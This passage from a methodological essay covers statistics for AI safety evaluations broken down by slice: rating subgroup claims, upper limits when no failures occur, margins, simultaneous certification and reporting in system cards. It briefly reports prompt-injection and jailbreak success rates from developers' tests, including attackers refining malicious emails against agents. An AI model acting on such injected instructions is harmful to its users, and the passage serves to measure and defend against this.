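As with ICEMAN, the rater first names one outcome, one scale and one attribute, and checks that the model could not have influenced the attribute. The rater should also specify whether the claim is that the slice fails too often, that it fails more than the rest, or that a change helped it less than the rest. The form suits the last two claims. For the first, the p-value in question 3 should come from a test against the limit set on the failure rate.

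Question 4 is stricter than ICEMAN's in one respect. Read literally, ICEMAN's version would allow the best answer for any analysis that adjusted for the number of comparisons, even if the result was then no longer significant. Question 5 covers categories as well as cut points because an evaluator can enlarge a gap by moving a few phishing prompts from fraud to cybercrime.

Question 7, about retesting, would be nearly useless in medicine. Almost no medical subgroup claim has had a replication attempt, so the answer would be the same for nearly every claim, and Schandelmaier and colleagues wanted questions whose answers vary. AI evaluators can often run a retest within a day, so the lack of one is informative.

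ICEMAN's upper limits still apply, with two additions. First, after a retest, the rater answers questions 1 to 4 for the retest alone and treats the original run as earlier evidence. Without this rule, a slice found by searching could never rate above low, however often the result recurred. Second, no claim can rate high until someone has checked the grader in that slice. The advice for each band also has to change. When a claim rates low, a doctor can reasonably use the overall result for the subgroup, but an evaluator should not assume that L fails 4% of the time. A low rating should lead to a retest if the possible harm justifies one.

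### Rating L before and after a retest

Suppose the evaluator listed all twenty slices in advance but predicted nothing about L. A retest with 400 fresh prompts then produces 36 failures.

| Question | Before the retest | After the retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Prediction | Probably lowers: no direction | Definitely raises: the retest plan named L |
| 2. Earlier evidence | Unclear: none | Probably raises: the original run |
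| 3. p-value | Probably lowers: 0.016 | Definitely raises: below 0.001 |
| 4. Comparisons | Definitely lowers: 0.32 after correction for twenty | Definitely raises: one comparison |
| 5. Boundaries | Definitely raises: the language of the prompt | Definitely raises: the same |
| 6. Grader and prompts | Unclear: not checked | Unclear: not checked |
| 7. Fresh data | Unclear: no retest | Definitely raises: above the threshold of 27 |
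| **Rating** | **Low** | **Moderate** |

Before the retest, the claim's credibility can be rated moderate at most, but low is more sensible because six of the seven answers count against the claim. A low rating also fits the 36% chance calculated earlier, which assumed that one slice in twenty is weak.

If the evaluator had named L as the only formal hypothesis because its safety data was machine-translated, Questions 1 and 4 would get the best answer. The claim would then rate higher, possibly moderate, on the same 9 failures. With a prior chance of 20% that L is weak, the calculation gives 73%.

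The 36 failures are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rating stays at moderate because a grader with the false alarms described earlier could flag that many answers by mistake. If people label answers in L and in other languages, and the gap remains, the claim can rate high.

Other results would have led to different ratings. With 24 failures, the retest falls short of its threshold and is inconclusive. That count is only 1.9 times as likely if L fails 8% of the time as if it fails 4%, so the chance that L fails 8% of the time rises from 36% to 51%, and the claim is on the border between low and moderate. With 16 failures, that chance drops below 1%, and the claim rates very low. L could still be slightly worse than the other languages, since the interval for its failure rate extends to 6.4%.

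### Rating a claim about a feature

The same form also works for interpretability. Suppose a researcher searches 10,000 features for an explanation of L's original 9 failures and finds a feature described as "polite requests". It is active on 5 of the 9 failures and on 9 of the 91 safe answers, which gives p = 0.002 by Fisher's exact test. The researcher claims that this feature is linked to failure in L.

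The claim rates very low even though Question 3 gets the best possible answer. The researcher found the feature by searching and made 10,000 comparisons without a correction, so two answers are "definitely lowers". The claim also has no earlier evidence behind it and was not tested on fresh data. About nine matches are expected by chance, so even if one real feature had also matched, a feature like this would have only about a 10% chance of being real. A reader who saw only the p-value would find the claim much more credible than it is.

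The 36 failures from the retest are new data. A feature that is active on a random 10% of prompts would be active on about 4 of them, and on 12 or more only about once in 8,000 tries. If "polite requests" is active on 18 of the 36, and on about 10% of the new safe answers, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. For question 6, the researcher should check that the feature's description predicts when it is active on other texts in L, and have people confirm that the 36 answers are unsafe. If both checks succeed, the claim can rate high.

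That rating would apply only to the link between the feature and failure, not to whether the feature contributes to failure. Schandelmaier and colleagues make the same distinction for patients, since an attribute can predict who benefits from a drug without being the reason. Politeness might be common in a template that is difficult for other reasons. To show that the feature contributes to the failures, the researcher would have to switch it off, rerun the prompts, and find that failures fall by more than when they switch off other features that are active equally often.

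## Showing that no slice is weak

Before a release, a developer usually wants to report that a model is safe in every slice, but failing to find a weak slice is poor evidence of that. Subgroup tests with the 20% to 30% power that Burke and colleagues consider typical miss a real difference 70% to 80% of the time. With 25% power and a 5% significance threshold, a non-significant result multiplies the odds of a real difference by 0.75 ÷ 0.95 = 0.79, so an evaluator who thought a slice had a 20% chance of being weak should lower that to 16%.

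Developers still cite non-significant results as reassurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which users combine disallowed text with images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI says that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". OpenAI gives no sample size or interval with that statement. To judge it, a reader would need to know how many prompts were used, how many each model failed, and whether both models answered the same ones. The two failure rates alone aren't enough, because the same rates could come from a test that would detect a small regression or from one that would miss a large one.

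The previous release gives a rough idea of how large an increase in failures the comparison could miss. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol scored 0.999 on the hate images, though OpenAI cautions against comparing scores from different cards. If the grader marks each answer safe or unsafe, a score that rounds to 0.999 requires at least 667 answers. Suppose each model gave 1,000 answers and Sol failed once. Even if Astra failed seven times, the difference would not be significant (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). The test would have 80% power only if the true failure rate had risen from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

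In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI similarly describes minor regressions on an image test as not statistically significant, though the changes are larger. On images related to extremism, the score fell from 0.986 for GPT-5.5 to 0.975 for Sol, so the failure rate rose from 1.4% to 2.5%. If each model had given 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the change in failure rate would run from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 2.3. Detecting a rise of this size with 80% power would take about 2,500 answers per model. A smaller test set makes it easier to report that no regression was significant, which is the wrong incentive for a safety evaluation.

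### No failures in 50 prompts

A slice with no failures at all looks more convincing. But if the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A slice with no failures in 50 prompts has a limit of 5.8%, so its failure rate could still be higher than the invented evaluation's overall 4%. This limit is one-sided; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 7.1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works within subgroups such as age and sex, but warns that it can make a side effect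 nobody has observed seem more common than it is. The limit is the highest failure rate that the data leave plausible, not an estimate of the actual rate.

OpenAI's tests of "dots", always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra, include several results with no failures.

| Test | Result | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's permission changes during a task | 0 failures in 17 cases | 16% |
| Misleading hints encourage the agent to act | 0 in 151 tasks | 2.0% |
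| An attacker refines a malicious email over many attempts | 0 in 2,638 attempts | 0.11% per attempt |
| The same test, counted by chain of attempts | 0 in 100 chains | 3.0% per chain |

The last two rows describe the same data. Attempts in a chain are related because the attacker builds each email on the response to the previous one. The 0.11% limit assumes the attempts are independent, while 3.0% is a safer limit on the chance that a whole chain succeeds. OpenAI acknowledges in its change log that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

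*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm. In the joint test described earlier, the Japanese grader caught 41 of one model's 81 unacceptable answers. If a grader with that detection rate flagged none of 50 answers, the upper limit on the true failure rate would be about 11.5%, compared with 5.8% for a grader that catches every failure.

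Unlike the rule of three, the formula can use a confidence level other than 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out the same advantage for its own expression. An evaluator who wants limits that hold for twenty slices at once can replace 0.05 with 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Since 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, each slice then needs twice as many prompts without a failure, 100 instead of 50, to keep the same upper limit of 5.8%.

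### Twelve safe clips

The content-moderation audit described earlier, *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, shows how a large test set can contain very little evidence about a slice. Its 790 video clips include 74 in which software could not confidently detect a language. The classifier was right about 72 of these, the highest accuracy of any group. But a false alarm can occur only on a safe clip, and only 12 of the 74 were safe. Both errors were false alarms, so this group's false alarm rate was 2 in 12, with an interval from 5% to 45%.

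The comparison with English gave p = 0.59, but in a simulation the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. The true gap would need to be roughly 36 to 41 percentage points for 80% power. Even the comparison between Vietnamese and English, with 142 and 46 safe clips, would need a Vietnamese false alarm rate of about 27% to 30% to reach that power, compared with 9% in English.

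The audit counted a gap as important only if it was at least 5 points. If both groups had a true rate of about 9%, an evaluator would need about 400 safe clips in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the true gap was smaller than this.

The auditors also looked for differences at earlier stages of the system, where they could use all 790 clips. The system cuts off each clip's transcribed speech and on-screen text after 64 word fragments. Vietnamese splits into more fragments than English, so the typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the typical English clip, a significant difference after correction (p = 0.042). This gives the developer a specific fault to investigate, which an auditor who tested only the decisions would have missed. The audit didn't establish whether the cutoff makes decisions about Vietnamese clips worse, because nobody retrained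 the system with a longer limit.

### Setting the margin first

Drug researchers have a standard method, the non-inferiority trial, for showing that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The new drug may be cheaper or easier to take, so it only has to work about as well. Investigators decide in advance how much worse it could be and still be acceptable. They assume that it is worse by at least this margin, and the trial succeeds only if the data rule that out. A small or uninformative trial therefore fails, whereas an ordinary test would find no significant difference, which can look reassuring.

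Suppose the evaluator sets a margin for L of 3 percentage points above the failure rate in the other languages. L passes if the upper end of the interval for the gap between the two rates is below 3 points. The table uses 90% intervals because each end of a 90% interval is a one-sided 95% limit. The comparison is always with the original 71 failures in 1,900 in the other languages.

| Failures in L | Gap in points (90% interval) | Verdict |
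| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 in 100 (the original run) | 5.3 (1.5 to 11.1) | Undecided |
| 4 in 100 | 0.3 (−2.1 to 4.9) | Undecided |
| 16 in 400 | 0.3 (−1.3 to 2.3) | Within the margin |
| 24 in 400 | 2.3 (0.4 to 4.6) | Undecided |
| 36 in 400 | 5.3 (3.0 to 8.0) | Just beyond the margin |

An observed failure rate of 4% passes with 400 prompts but not with 100. With 100 prompts, L would need 2 failures or fewer to pass, and a slice with a true rate of 4% would have that few only 23% of the time. To give such a slice an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 380 prompts, or about 1,300 if the margin is 1.5 points.

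With 24 failures, L is significantly worse than the rest, but the evaluator can't tell whether the difference is tolerable. In a large enough evaluation, even a gap of half a point would be significant, though still well within the margin.

The margin has to be based on a judgement about harm. A margin of three points above 3.7% allows a slice to fail almost twice as often as the others, which might be reasonable for mild insults but not for bioweapons. An evaluator who chooses the margin after the run can always pick one just wide enough for L to pass. Passing a margin for the gap also does not show that the model is safe overall. With 16 failures in 400, L's own failure rate has an upper limit of 5.9%, so L would pass the 3-point margin even though the data do not show that it meets the 5% limit used earlier as an example. A developer who cares about both the gap and the failure rate itself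 should set a limit for each before the run.

Poor measurement is more dangerous here than in a search for weak slices. Suppose L truly fails 8% of the time and the other languages 4%, but the grader catches only half of the failures in every language. The measured rates are 4% and 2%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2. L will pass with enough prompts, and adding more will make the wrong result look more certain. An evaluator should check the grader before reporting that a slice passed, just as they would before reporting that it was weak.

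### Certifying many slices at once

Whether to correct for testing twenty slices depends on the claim. To show that no slice exceeds the margin, the evaluator can test each slice at the 5% level without a correction, provided that all twenty must pass. If the claim is false, at least one slice is beyond the margin, and that slice has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, requiring every slice to pass reduces power. With 380 prompts per slice, twenty sound slices would all pass only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 840 prompts per slice, or 16,800 in total.

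The evaluator may instead want to list whichever slices pass. This does require a correction, because a longer list gives bad slices more chances to appear on it. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide limits that hold for all groups at once, even if the groups overlap. For an upper limit on each slice's gap, their method works as follows:

1. Calculate the gap between each slice's failure rate and the target, such as the overall rate.
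2. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original cases, allowing repeats, and recalculate every gap.
3. Record the largest amount by which any new gap falls below the original one, after scaling for the size of the slice.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that 95% of these largest errors do not exceed. Convert it back to each slice's own scale and add it to that slice's observed gap.

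Because the method controls the largest error across slices, a reader can pick any slice after seeing the results, and its limit will still be valid. The errors are scaled because estimates for tiny slices fluctuate most and would otherwise make the limits for the other slices too wide to be useful. Cherian and Candès scale by approximately the standard error for slices above a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, and accept much wider limits for smaller ones.

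The guarantee holds only in large samples. In one set of simulations with a target of 90%, all the limits held at once in 81% to 85% of trials with 100 to 400 cases, and in about 88% with 800 or 1,600. The method also failed to certify many eligible groups. For one tolerance, it certified 15% of them with 100 cases and 74% with 1,600. When failures are rare, exact limits with a Bonferroni correction are safer, though less efficient for overlapping slices.

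Cherian and Candès applied their methods to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its developer had defended it partly by reporting no significant racial bias in how often people with high-risk scores went on to reoffend. Cherian and Candès instead calculated a lower bound on the racial difference. With 90% confidence, the share who reoffended was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American than for white defendants, so high-risk scores were not less reliable for African-Americans as a whole. Using simultaneous intervals for groups defined by race, sex and age together, they could confirm this for several African-American subgroups but not all. A certificate applies only to the measure it was calculated for. On a different measure, the share of people who did not reoffend but still received high-risk scores, they flagged nearly every group under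 25 as at least 5 points worse than average.

The method controls errors more strictly for certificates than for flags. It limits the chance of issuing even one false certificate to a set level, while for flags it uses Benjamini-Hochberg, which limits only the expected share that are false. This suits safety evaluations, where a flag can lead to a retest but a certificate usually ends the investigation.

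Readers should also check what a test assumes by default. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests many groups against a stated tolerance, but assumes that each group is within it until the data show otherwise, so a group that is not flagged has not been shown to be within tolerance. One of its simulations divides 1,000 observations among 26 groups, or about 38 per group, with a tolerance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. At that size, a group whose true disparity was twice the tolerance would go unflagged more than half the time, even before correcting for the number of groups.

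### Passed, failed and undecided

Schnell and colleagues (2016) developed credible subgroups, a way to present such results for clinical trials, where investigators want to know which kinds of patients benefit from a treatment. The method gives two sets of patients. *Using the Bayesian credible subgroups method to identify populations benefiting from treatment* explains them in an analysis of the Look AHEAD diabetes trial. The smaller, "exclusive" set is meant to contain only patients who benefit, and the larger, "inclusive" set is meant to contain everyone who does. Patients outside the larger set have been shown not to benefit by the required amount. For patients in the larger set but not the smaller one, the evidence is inconclusive.

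*Bayesian credible subgroup identification for treatment effectiveness in time-to-event data* gives the formal condition. If B is the true set of patients who benefit, D the smaller set and S the larger one, then

P(D ⊆ B ⊆ S | data) > 1 − α

where α is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%. The probability applies to the two sets as a whole. Listing every patient type with a 95% probability of benefit would be less strict. If twenty slices each had an independent 95% chance of being within the margin, the chance that all of them were would be only 36%.

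For AI slices, B is the set of slices whose true failure rate is tolerable. An evaluator can produce the same three categories without a Bayesian model by using exact confidence limits with a Bonferroni correction. Suppose the highest tolerable rate is 7%, 3 percentage points above the overall rate of 4%.

| Verdict for a slice | Failures in 100 prompts | Failures in 1,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
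| Shown to be below 7% | 0 | 47 or fewer |
| Undecided | 1 to 15 | 48 to 94 |
| Shown to be above 7% | 16 or more | 95 or more |

In the invented evaluation, only slices with no failures pass. L and every other slice with a failure are undecided, even though L's result is not significant after correction and most of the others look ordinary. If each slice had 1,000 prompts, one with a true failure rate of 4% would pass about 89% of the time.

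A Bayesian version can reach verdicts with less data by sharing information between slices, but *Chiseling* (2025), a paper on selecting subgroups, notes that the validity of Bayesian methods depends on a well-specified prior. In the earlier example of one weak slice among twenty, shrinkage under a normal prior gave the weak slice, whose true rate was 8%, an interval of 3.2% to 6.4%. The upper end is below 7%, so the evaluator would have certified the one slice that should have failed.

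The evaluator should report undecided slices by name, with their intervals, separately from those that passed. Calling the whole inclusive set "slices with no demonstrated weakness" would be accurate but would encourage readers to treat L as safe. More prompts will resolve many undecided slices, but not those close to the limit. A slice with a true failure rate of 8% would remain undecided in about 95% of evaluations with 1,000 prompts per slice. The evaluator would need about 8,900 prompts for that slice to show with 80% power that its failure rate exceeds 7%.

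## Reporting results by slice and acting on them

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, long documents that they release with new models. Even within one card, a reader can learn more about a slice from some tables than from others.

In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports safety by category on prompts drawn from real use. It built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Readers can use these rates to compare two models within a category, but not to estimate how often users get unsafe answers. A low score in one category also doesn't necessarily mean the model is weaker there, because the prompts in that category may be harder.

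Even a comparison between models may favour the newer one if the test prompts were chosen because the older one failed on them. Suppose two models each fail on 50 of the same 1,000 prompts, with 10 failures in common. On a test made of the older model's 50 failures, the older model fails every time and the newer one only 20% of the time, although their failure rates on the full set are equal. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), which attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. It reports 95% intervals on this set for biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so that half also tests whether Astra's robustness extends beyond the attacks it was trained on.

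### One rate for sixteen areas and seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The main table combines them into a single rate for each model, with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its own site, claude.ai. Here are three of the models, with the rates turned into failures:

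| Model | Failures without a system prompt | Failures on claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 1.46% (± 0.14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (± 0.15) | 0.80% (± 0.07) |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 fails 1.7 points more often than Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances, but doesn't give the failure rate for those requests alongside that claim. If the 16 areas have equal numbers of prompts, the gap on illegal substances must be more than 13 points to account for over half of the overall gap. Some of this may come from the grading, which Anthropic describes as deliberately conservative. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

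The margins suggest how many answers each rate is based on. If they are 95% intervals and the answers are independent, ±0.73 corresponds to about 3,600 answers and ±0.16 to about 53,000. Dividing 3,600 answers evenly among the 112 combinations of area and language would leave about 32 for each. Two failures in 32 answers would give a 95% interval of 1.7% to 20%, so a table of all 112 combinations would be mostly noise. Reporting results separately for the 16 areas and the 7 languages would be much more useful.

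The system prompt also reverses which model does better. It cuts failures by 91% for Fable 5.1 and by 60% for Opus 5, and this interaction is far too large for the margins of error to explain. Fable 5.1 is therefore weaker than Opus 5 for developers who use the models without a system prompt, but not for people who use claude.ai.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported a slightly higher failure rate than for Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances. Seeing the same weakness in a second model makes the finding more credible, but a separate evaluation would be stronger evidence, because a fault in the prompts or the grader could produce both results.

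Comparing a combined score across cards is risky because the categories in it change, and adding a hard category lowers the score even if the model stays the same. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added illegal substances as a new category in April 2026.

The results that look safest are often reported with the least information about uncertainty. Anthropic's child safety table for Fable 5.1 gives one safe-response rate as 99.90% ± 0.15%, a range that extends above 100%, and gives no margin for results of exactly 100%. Wilson score intervals would avoid both problems.

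### What denominators make possible

Some of Anthropic's summaries include the counts readers need to do their own calculations. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 answered all 300 harmful election requests safely, so a reader can calculate an upper limit of 1.0% on the failure rate. It also reports that 2 of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it was operating a screen, compared with 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic calls this difference indistinguishable from noise, and the counts support this (p = 0.45).

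Repeated answers to the same prompt also make the effective sample size uncertain. To measure how often Haiku 5.5 refuses harmful coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 requests ten times each and reports a refusal rate of 84.3%. The margin of error is about 3 points if all 610 answers are independent and about 9 points if repeated answers to a request are always the same. Anthropic reports both the number of requests and the number of answers, so readers can calculate either margin.

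The clearest example of a useful split concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time overall:

| Task | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.2% |
| Using tools | 4.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 24.4% |

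Someone who wants Haiku 5.5 to operate a computer should base their plans on the 24.4% figure. Anthropic also reports a second test, with a different attacker, in which fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded on computer tasks. The figures differ partly because the first allows 15 attempts and the second counts each attempt separately. But with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success only about 1.5% of the time. The attackers and scenarios must matter too, so neither figure is the model's general failure rate on computer tasks.

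Google used a third format in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro. The card listed changes from the previous model on a few broad safety tests, with all languages other than English grouped under one heading. Readers could see whether the combined result had changed, but not which languages caused the change.

### Drawing the forest plot

A forest plot shows every slice's estimate and interval on a common axis. The chart below plots the invented evaluation, with the twenty slices lettered A to T. Each "o" is an observed failure rate, the dashes are its 95% interval, and the vertical line marks the overall rate of 4%. Slice X is an additional slice of 60 prompts that mention a relative, which the evaluator noticed only while reading the failures.

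```
         Failures  Failure rate
Listed before the run
A         4/100     -----o------------
B         2/100   ---o---|------
C         7/100         -|-----o-------------
D         3/100    ----o-|---------
E         5/100      ----|-o------------
F         2/100   ---o---|------
G         4/100     -----o------------
H         0/100  o-------|
I         6/100        --|---o-------------
J         3/100    ----o-|---------
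K         2/100   ---o---|------
L         9/100          | --------o--------------
M         4/100     -----o------------
N         5/100      ----|-o------------
O         2/100   ---o---|------
P         7/100         -|-----o-------------
Q         3/100    ----o-|---------
R         6/100        --|---o-------------
S         2/100   ---o---|------
T         4/100     -----o------------

All     80/2000        --o--

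Found by searching afterwards
X          8/60          |     -------------o---------------------

                 0         5         10        15        20        25%

Any difference among A to T: p = 0.20
L against the rest: p = 0.016 (0.32 after correction for 20 slices)
```

The rows follow the order of the plan because sorting them by result would make even twenty equally safe slices appear to show a steady trend. X is shown separately because its interval is not adjusted for the search that found it, and because its prompts also belong to other slices. The axis starts at zero and extends far enough to show every interval in full. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so it could not show H, which had no failures.

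The quickest way to read the chart is to look for rows whose intervals miss the overall line. L's interval lies entirely above it and H's entirely below. This is a better check than comparing the highest row with the lowest, but it still involves twenty separate tests at roughly the 5% level, with the 62% chance of a false alarm calculated earlier, so the result of the test across all slices belongs on the chart.

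A slice whose row touches the line may also be weak. A slice with a true failure rate of 8% would touch it in about 45% of evaluations. Slices with fewer prompts have wider intervals, which touch the line more often, so the least tested slices tend to look the most ordinary. The line is also less useful when one slice supplies most of the data, because that slice then largely determines the line's position.

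A chart comparing two versions of a model needs two vertical lines, one for no change and one for the overall change. In the earlier example, the new model cut the overall odds of failure to 0.375 times their old level. L's odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval of 0.35 to 2.3, so its row crosses both lines. Readers who look at only one line will conclude either that the upgrade did nothing in L (the no-change line) or that it worked as well there as anywhere (the overall line), so this chart should also include the interaction result. A logarithmic axis suits ratios because it puts halved and doubled odds at equal distances from 1.

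This assumes that every row measures the same thing. In its tests of longer conversations, Anthropic grades each risk area by its own rubric and warns against comparing scores across areas. An overall line through those scores would be meaningless, so the right chart would give each area its own panel and compare models within it.

### Wording a result for L

The chart needs a table beside it, because a reader cannot recover exact counts from the length of a line. L's row could look like this:

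| Item | Entry for L |
| --- | --- |
| Listed before the run | Yes, one of 20, with no predicted direction |
| Unsafe answers | 9 of 100 distinct prompts, one answer each |
| Failure rate (95% interval) | 9.0% (4.8% to 16.2%) |
| Gap from the other 19 slices (95% interval) | 5.3 points (1.0 to 12.5) |
| p-value, alone and corrected for 20 slices | 0.016 and 0.32 |
| Grader checked by a speaker of L | No |
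| Credibility | Low |
| Next step | Retest on 400 new prompts |

Most people will read only the summary, so the two most likely misreadings need a sentence each. The first guards against a false alarm:

The model gave unsafe answers to 9 of 100 prompts in slice L, compared with 3.7% of prompts elsewhere. Even if all 20 slices were equally safe, about a third of evaluations would contain a slice with a result this bad. L is therefore a candidate for retesting, not a confirmed weakness.

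The second guards against false reassurance:

> The true failure rate in L could be as high as 16%, and no speaker of L has checked the grader, so this evaluation does not show that the model is safe in L.

Both sentences are necessary because a busy reader who sees only the first will think L is fine, and one who sees only the second will think it is dangerous. The phrase "no significant difference after correction" would also be accurate, but it would have the same fault as OpenAI's sentence about hate images.

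### What the standards require

Medicine has the most specific rules. Under CONSORT 2025, investigators should describe any subgroup analyses and distinguish those they planned from those they added later. For each main outcome, they should report the number of patients analysed, the result in each arm and the effect size with its interval. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, they should report both absolute and relative effects. CONSORT 2025 sets no limit on the number of subgroups. It was written for outcomes such as death and stroke, so it has no item on a grader that makes more mistakes in one subgroup than another.

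In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. It advises evaluators to quantify statistical uncertainty, share details of how they ran the test and limit their claims to what the results support. Following this advice for every slice would cover most of what this section recommends. But the guide covers benchmarks in general and has no counterpart to CONSORT's item on planned and unplanned subgroups.

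The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Signatories promise to run rigorous evaluations and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can interpret the results independently. Five samples help to show what a test is like, but they are too few to show much about slices. In the invented evaluation, there is only a 23% chance that any of the five would be in L. The Code doesn't require results by language or user group.

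A developer could therefore satisfy all the AI rules with one overall rate and an interval around it. Anthropic's table of harmful requests already includes both.

### When to act on a doubtful result

A developer has to decide what to do about L while the evidence is still mixed. In doing so, they have to consider how much harm a weakness would do, which the credibility rating leaves out.

Suppose the developer considers leaving a real weakness unfixed 10 times as bad as spending the effort to fix L. If the weakness is real with probability p, doing nothing is on average 10p times as bad as fixing L, so the fix is worthwhile whenever p is above 10%. (The earlier threshold of 1 in 11 was slightly lower because it counted the effort of a check only when the slice turned out to be sound.) L had a 36% chance of being weak, assuming that one slice in twenty is. This is well above 10%, so a claim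 of low credibility can justify a fix.

The threshold depends on the fix. With invented costs for three possible responses:

| Response | Cost | Worthwhile above | At 36% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect more safety data in L | 1 | 10% | Yes |
| Use a stricter filter in L | 3 | 30% | Yes, narrowly |
| Withhold the model from speakers of L | 6 | 60% | No |

These thresholds assume that the response fully fixes the weakness. If new data had only a 50% chance of fixing it, the threshold in the first row would double to 20%. The thresholds also fall as the potential harm rises. For a slice about biological weapons, the harm from an unfixed weakness might be 1,000 instead of 10, so even a 1% chance that the weakness is real would justify all three responses.

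Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 show that a real fix can also increase needless refusals. The claude.ai system prompt cut failures on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, but refusals of benign requests on sensitive subjects rose from zero to 0.34%. If one sensitive request in a hundred were harmful, then over 10,000 requests the prompt would prevent about 5 unsafe answers and cause about 34 needless refusals. It would be worth using if an unsafe answer were at least seven times as bad as a needless refusal. This is only a rough estimate because test prompts differ from real requests, but a developer could run the same calculation for a stricter filter in L.

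Retesting is often better than acting immediately. Suppose testing 400 new prompts in L costs 0.1, and the failure rate in L is either 8%, with probability 36%, or 4%, with probability 64%.

| Policy | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 3.6 |
| Fix L now | 1.0 |
| Retest, and fix L if at least 27 prompts fail | 0.97 |
| Retest, and fix L if at least 21 prompts fail | 0.58 |

The threshold of 27 comes from the earlier follow-up plan, which was designed to avoid confirming weaknesses that don't exist. It is too strict for deciding on a fix, because it misses about 15% of real weaknesses and each miss carries a loss of 10. At 21 failures, the chance that L is weak is just above 10%, which is enough to justify a fix. With 24 failures, which is between the two thresholds, the developer should therefore report that the retest did not confirm the weakness, but apply the fix anyway.

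The developer should write down these thresholds before seeing the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November 2026 system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the company that its new model does not reach the second threshold for biological risk. But he complains that the scores keep rising and nobody has made clear what score would have reached the threshold. Without a threshold set in advance, a reader can't tell whether a result was acceptable or the developer moved the threshold to accept it.

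### Ticagrelor in North America

A regulator had to make a decision of this kind after the 2009 PLATO trial. The trial compared ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the older drug clopidogrel in 18,624 patients who had had a heart attack or a similar emergency. Within a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 11.7% on clopidogrel. But among the 1,814 patients in North America, the rate was higher on ticagrelor (11.9%) than on clopidogrel (9.6%). The test for an interaction between treatment and region gave p = 0.05.

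On its own, this is weak evidence, because the investigators had examined about thirty subgroups and had not predicted that the drug would do worse in North America. In 2011, Mahaffey and colleagues calculated that even if ticagrelor worked equally well everywhere, there was a 32% chance that results in at least one of the trial's four regions would favour clopidogrel.

They then looked for an explanation among 37 characteristics of the patients and their treatment. Only the dose of aspirin that patients took alongside the trial drug accounted for much of the difference. More than half of the American patients took at least 300 mg a day, compared with about 2% elsewhere, and ticagrelor did worse in patients on high doses. This explanation also has weaknesses. It was the best of 37 candidates, and doctors chose the continuing dose after randomisation, so patients on high doses may have differed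 in other ways. ICEMAN excludes attributes determined after randomisation.

The FDA asked for further analyses of the regional result, then approved ticagrelor in July 2011 with a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, that patients should avoid aspirin doses above 100 mg because they reduce the drug's effectiveness. It could instead have ignored the result, or refused approval until the manufacturer ran another trial in North America.

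That choice makes sense even if the explanation is probably wrong. The warning prevents heart attacks and deaths if aspirin dose matters, and does patients little harm if it doesn't, since they can take a low dose instead. Refusing approval on the same evidence would have been much more harmful, because Americans would have gone without a drug that was better for patients overall. The FDA had made that kind of mistake when it approved aspirin for threatened stroke in men only.

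A developer with a doubtful result in L could respond similarly, for example by warning business customers that L is thinly tested and suggesting that they add their own safety instructions. Anthropic does something like this when it encourages developers who build on its models to add safeguards through their system prompts.

### Whether to publish every slice

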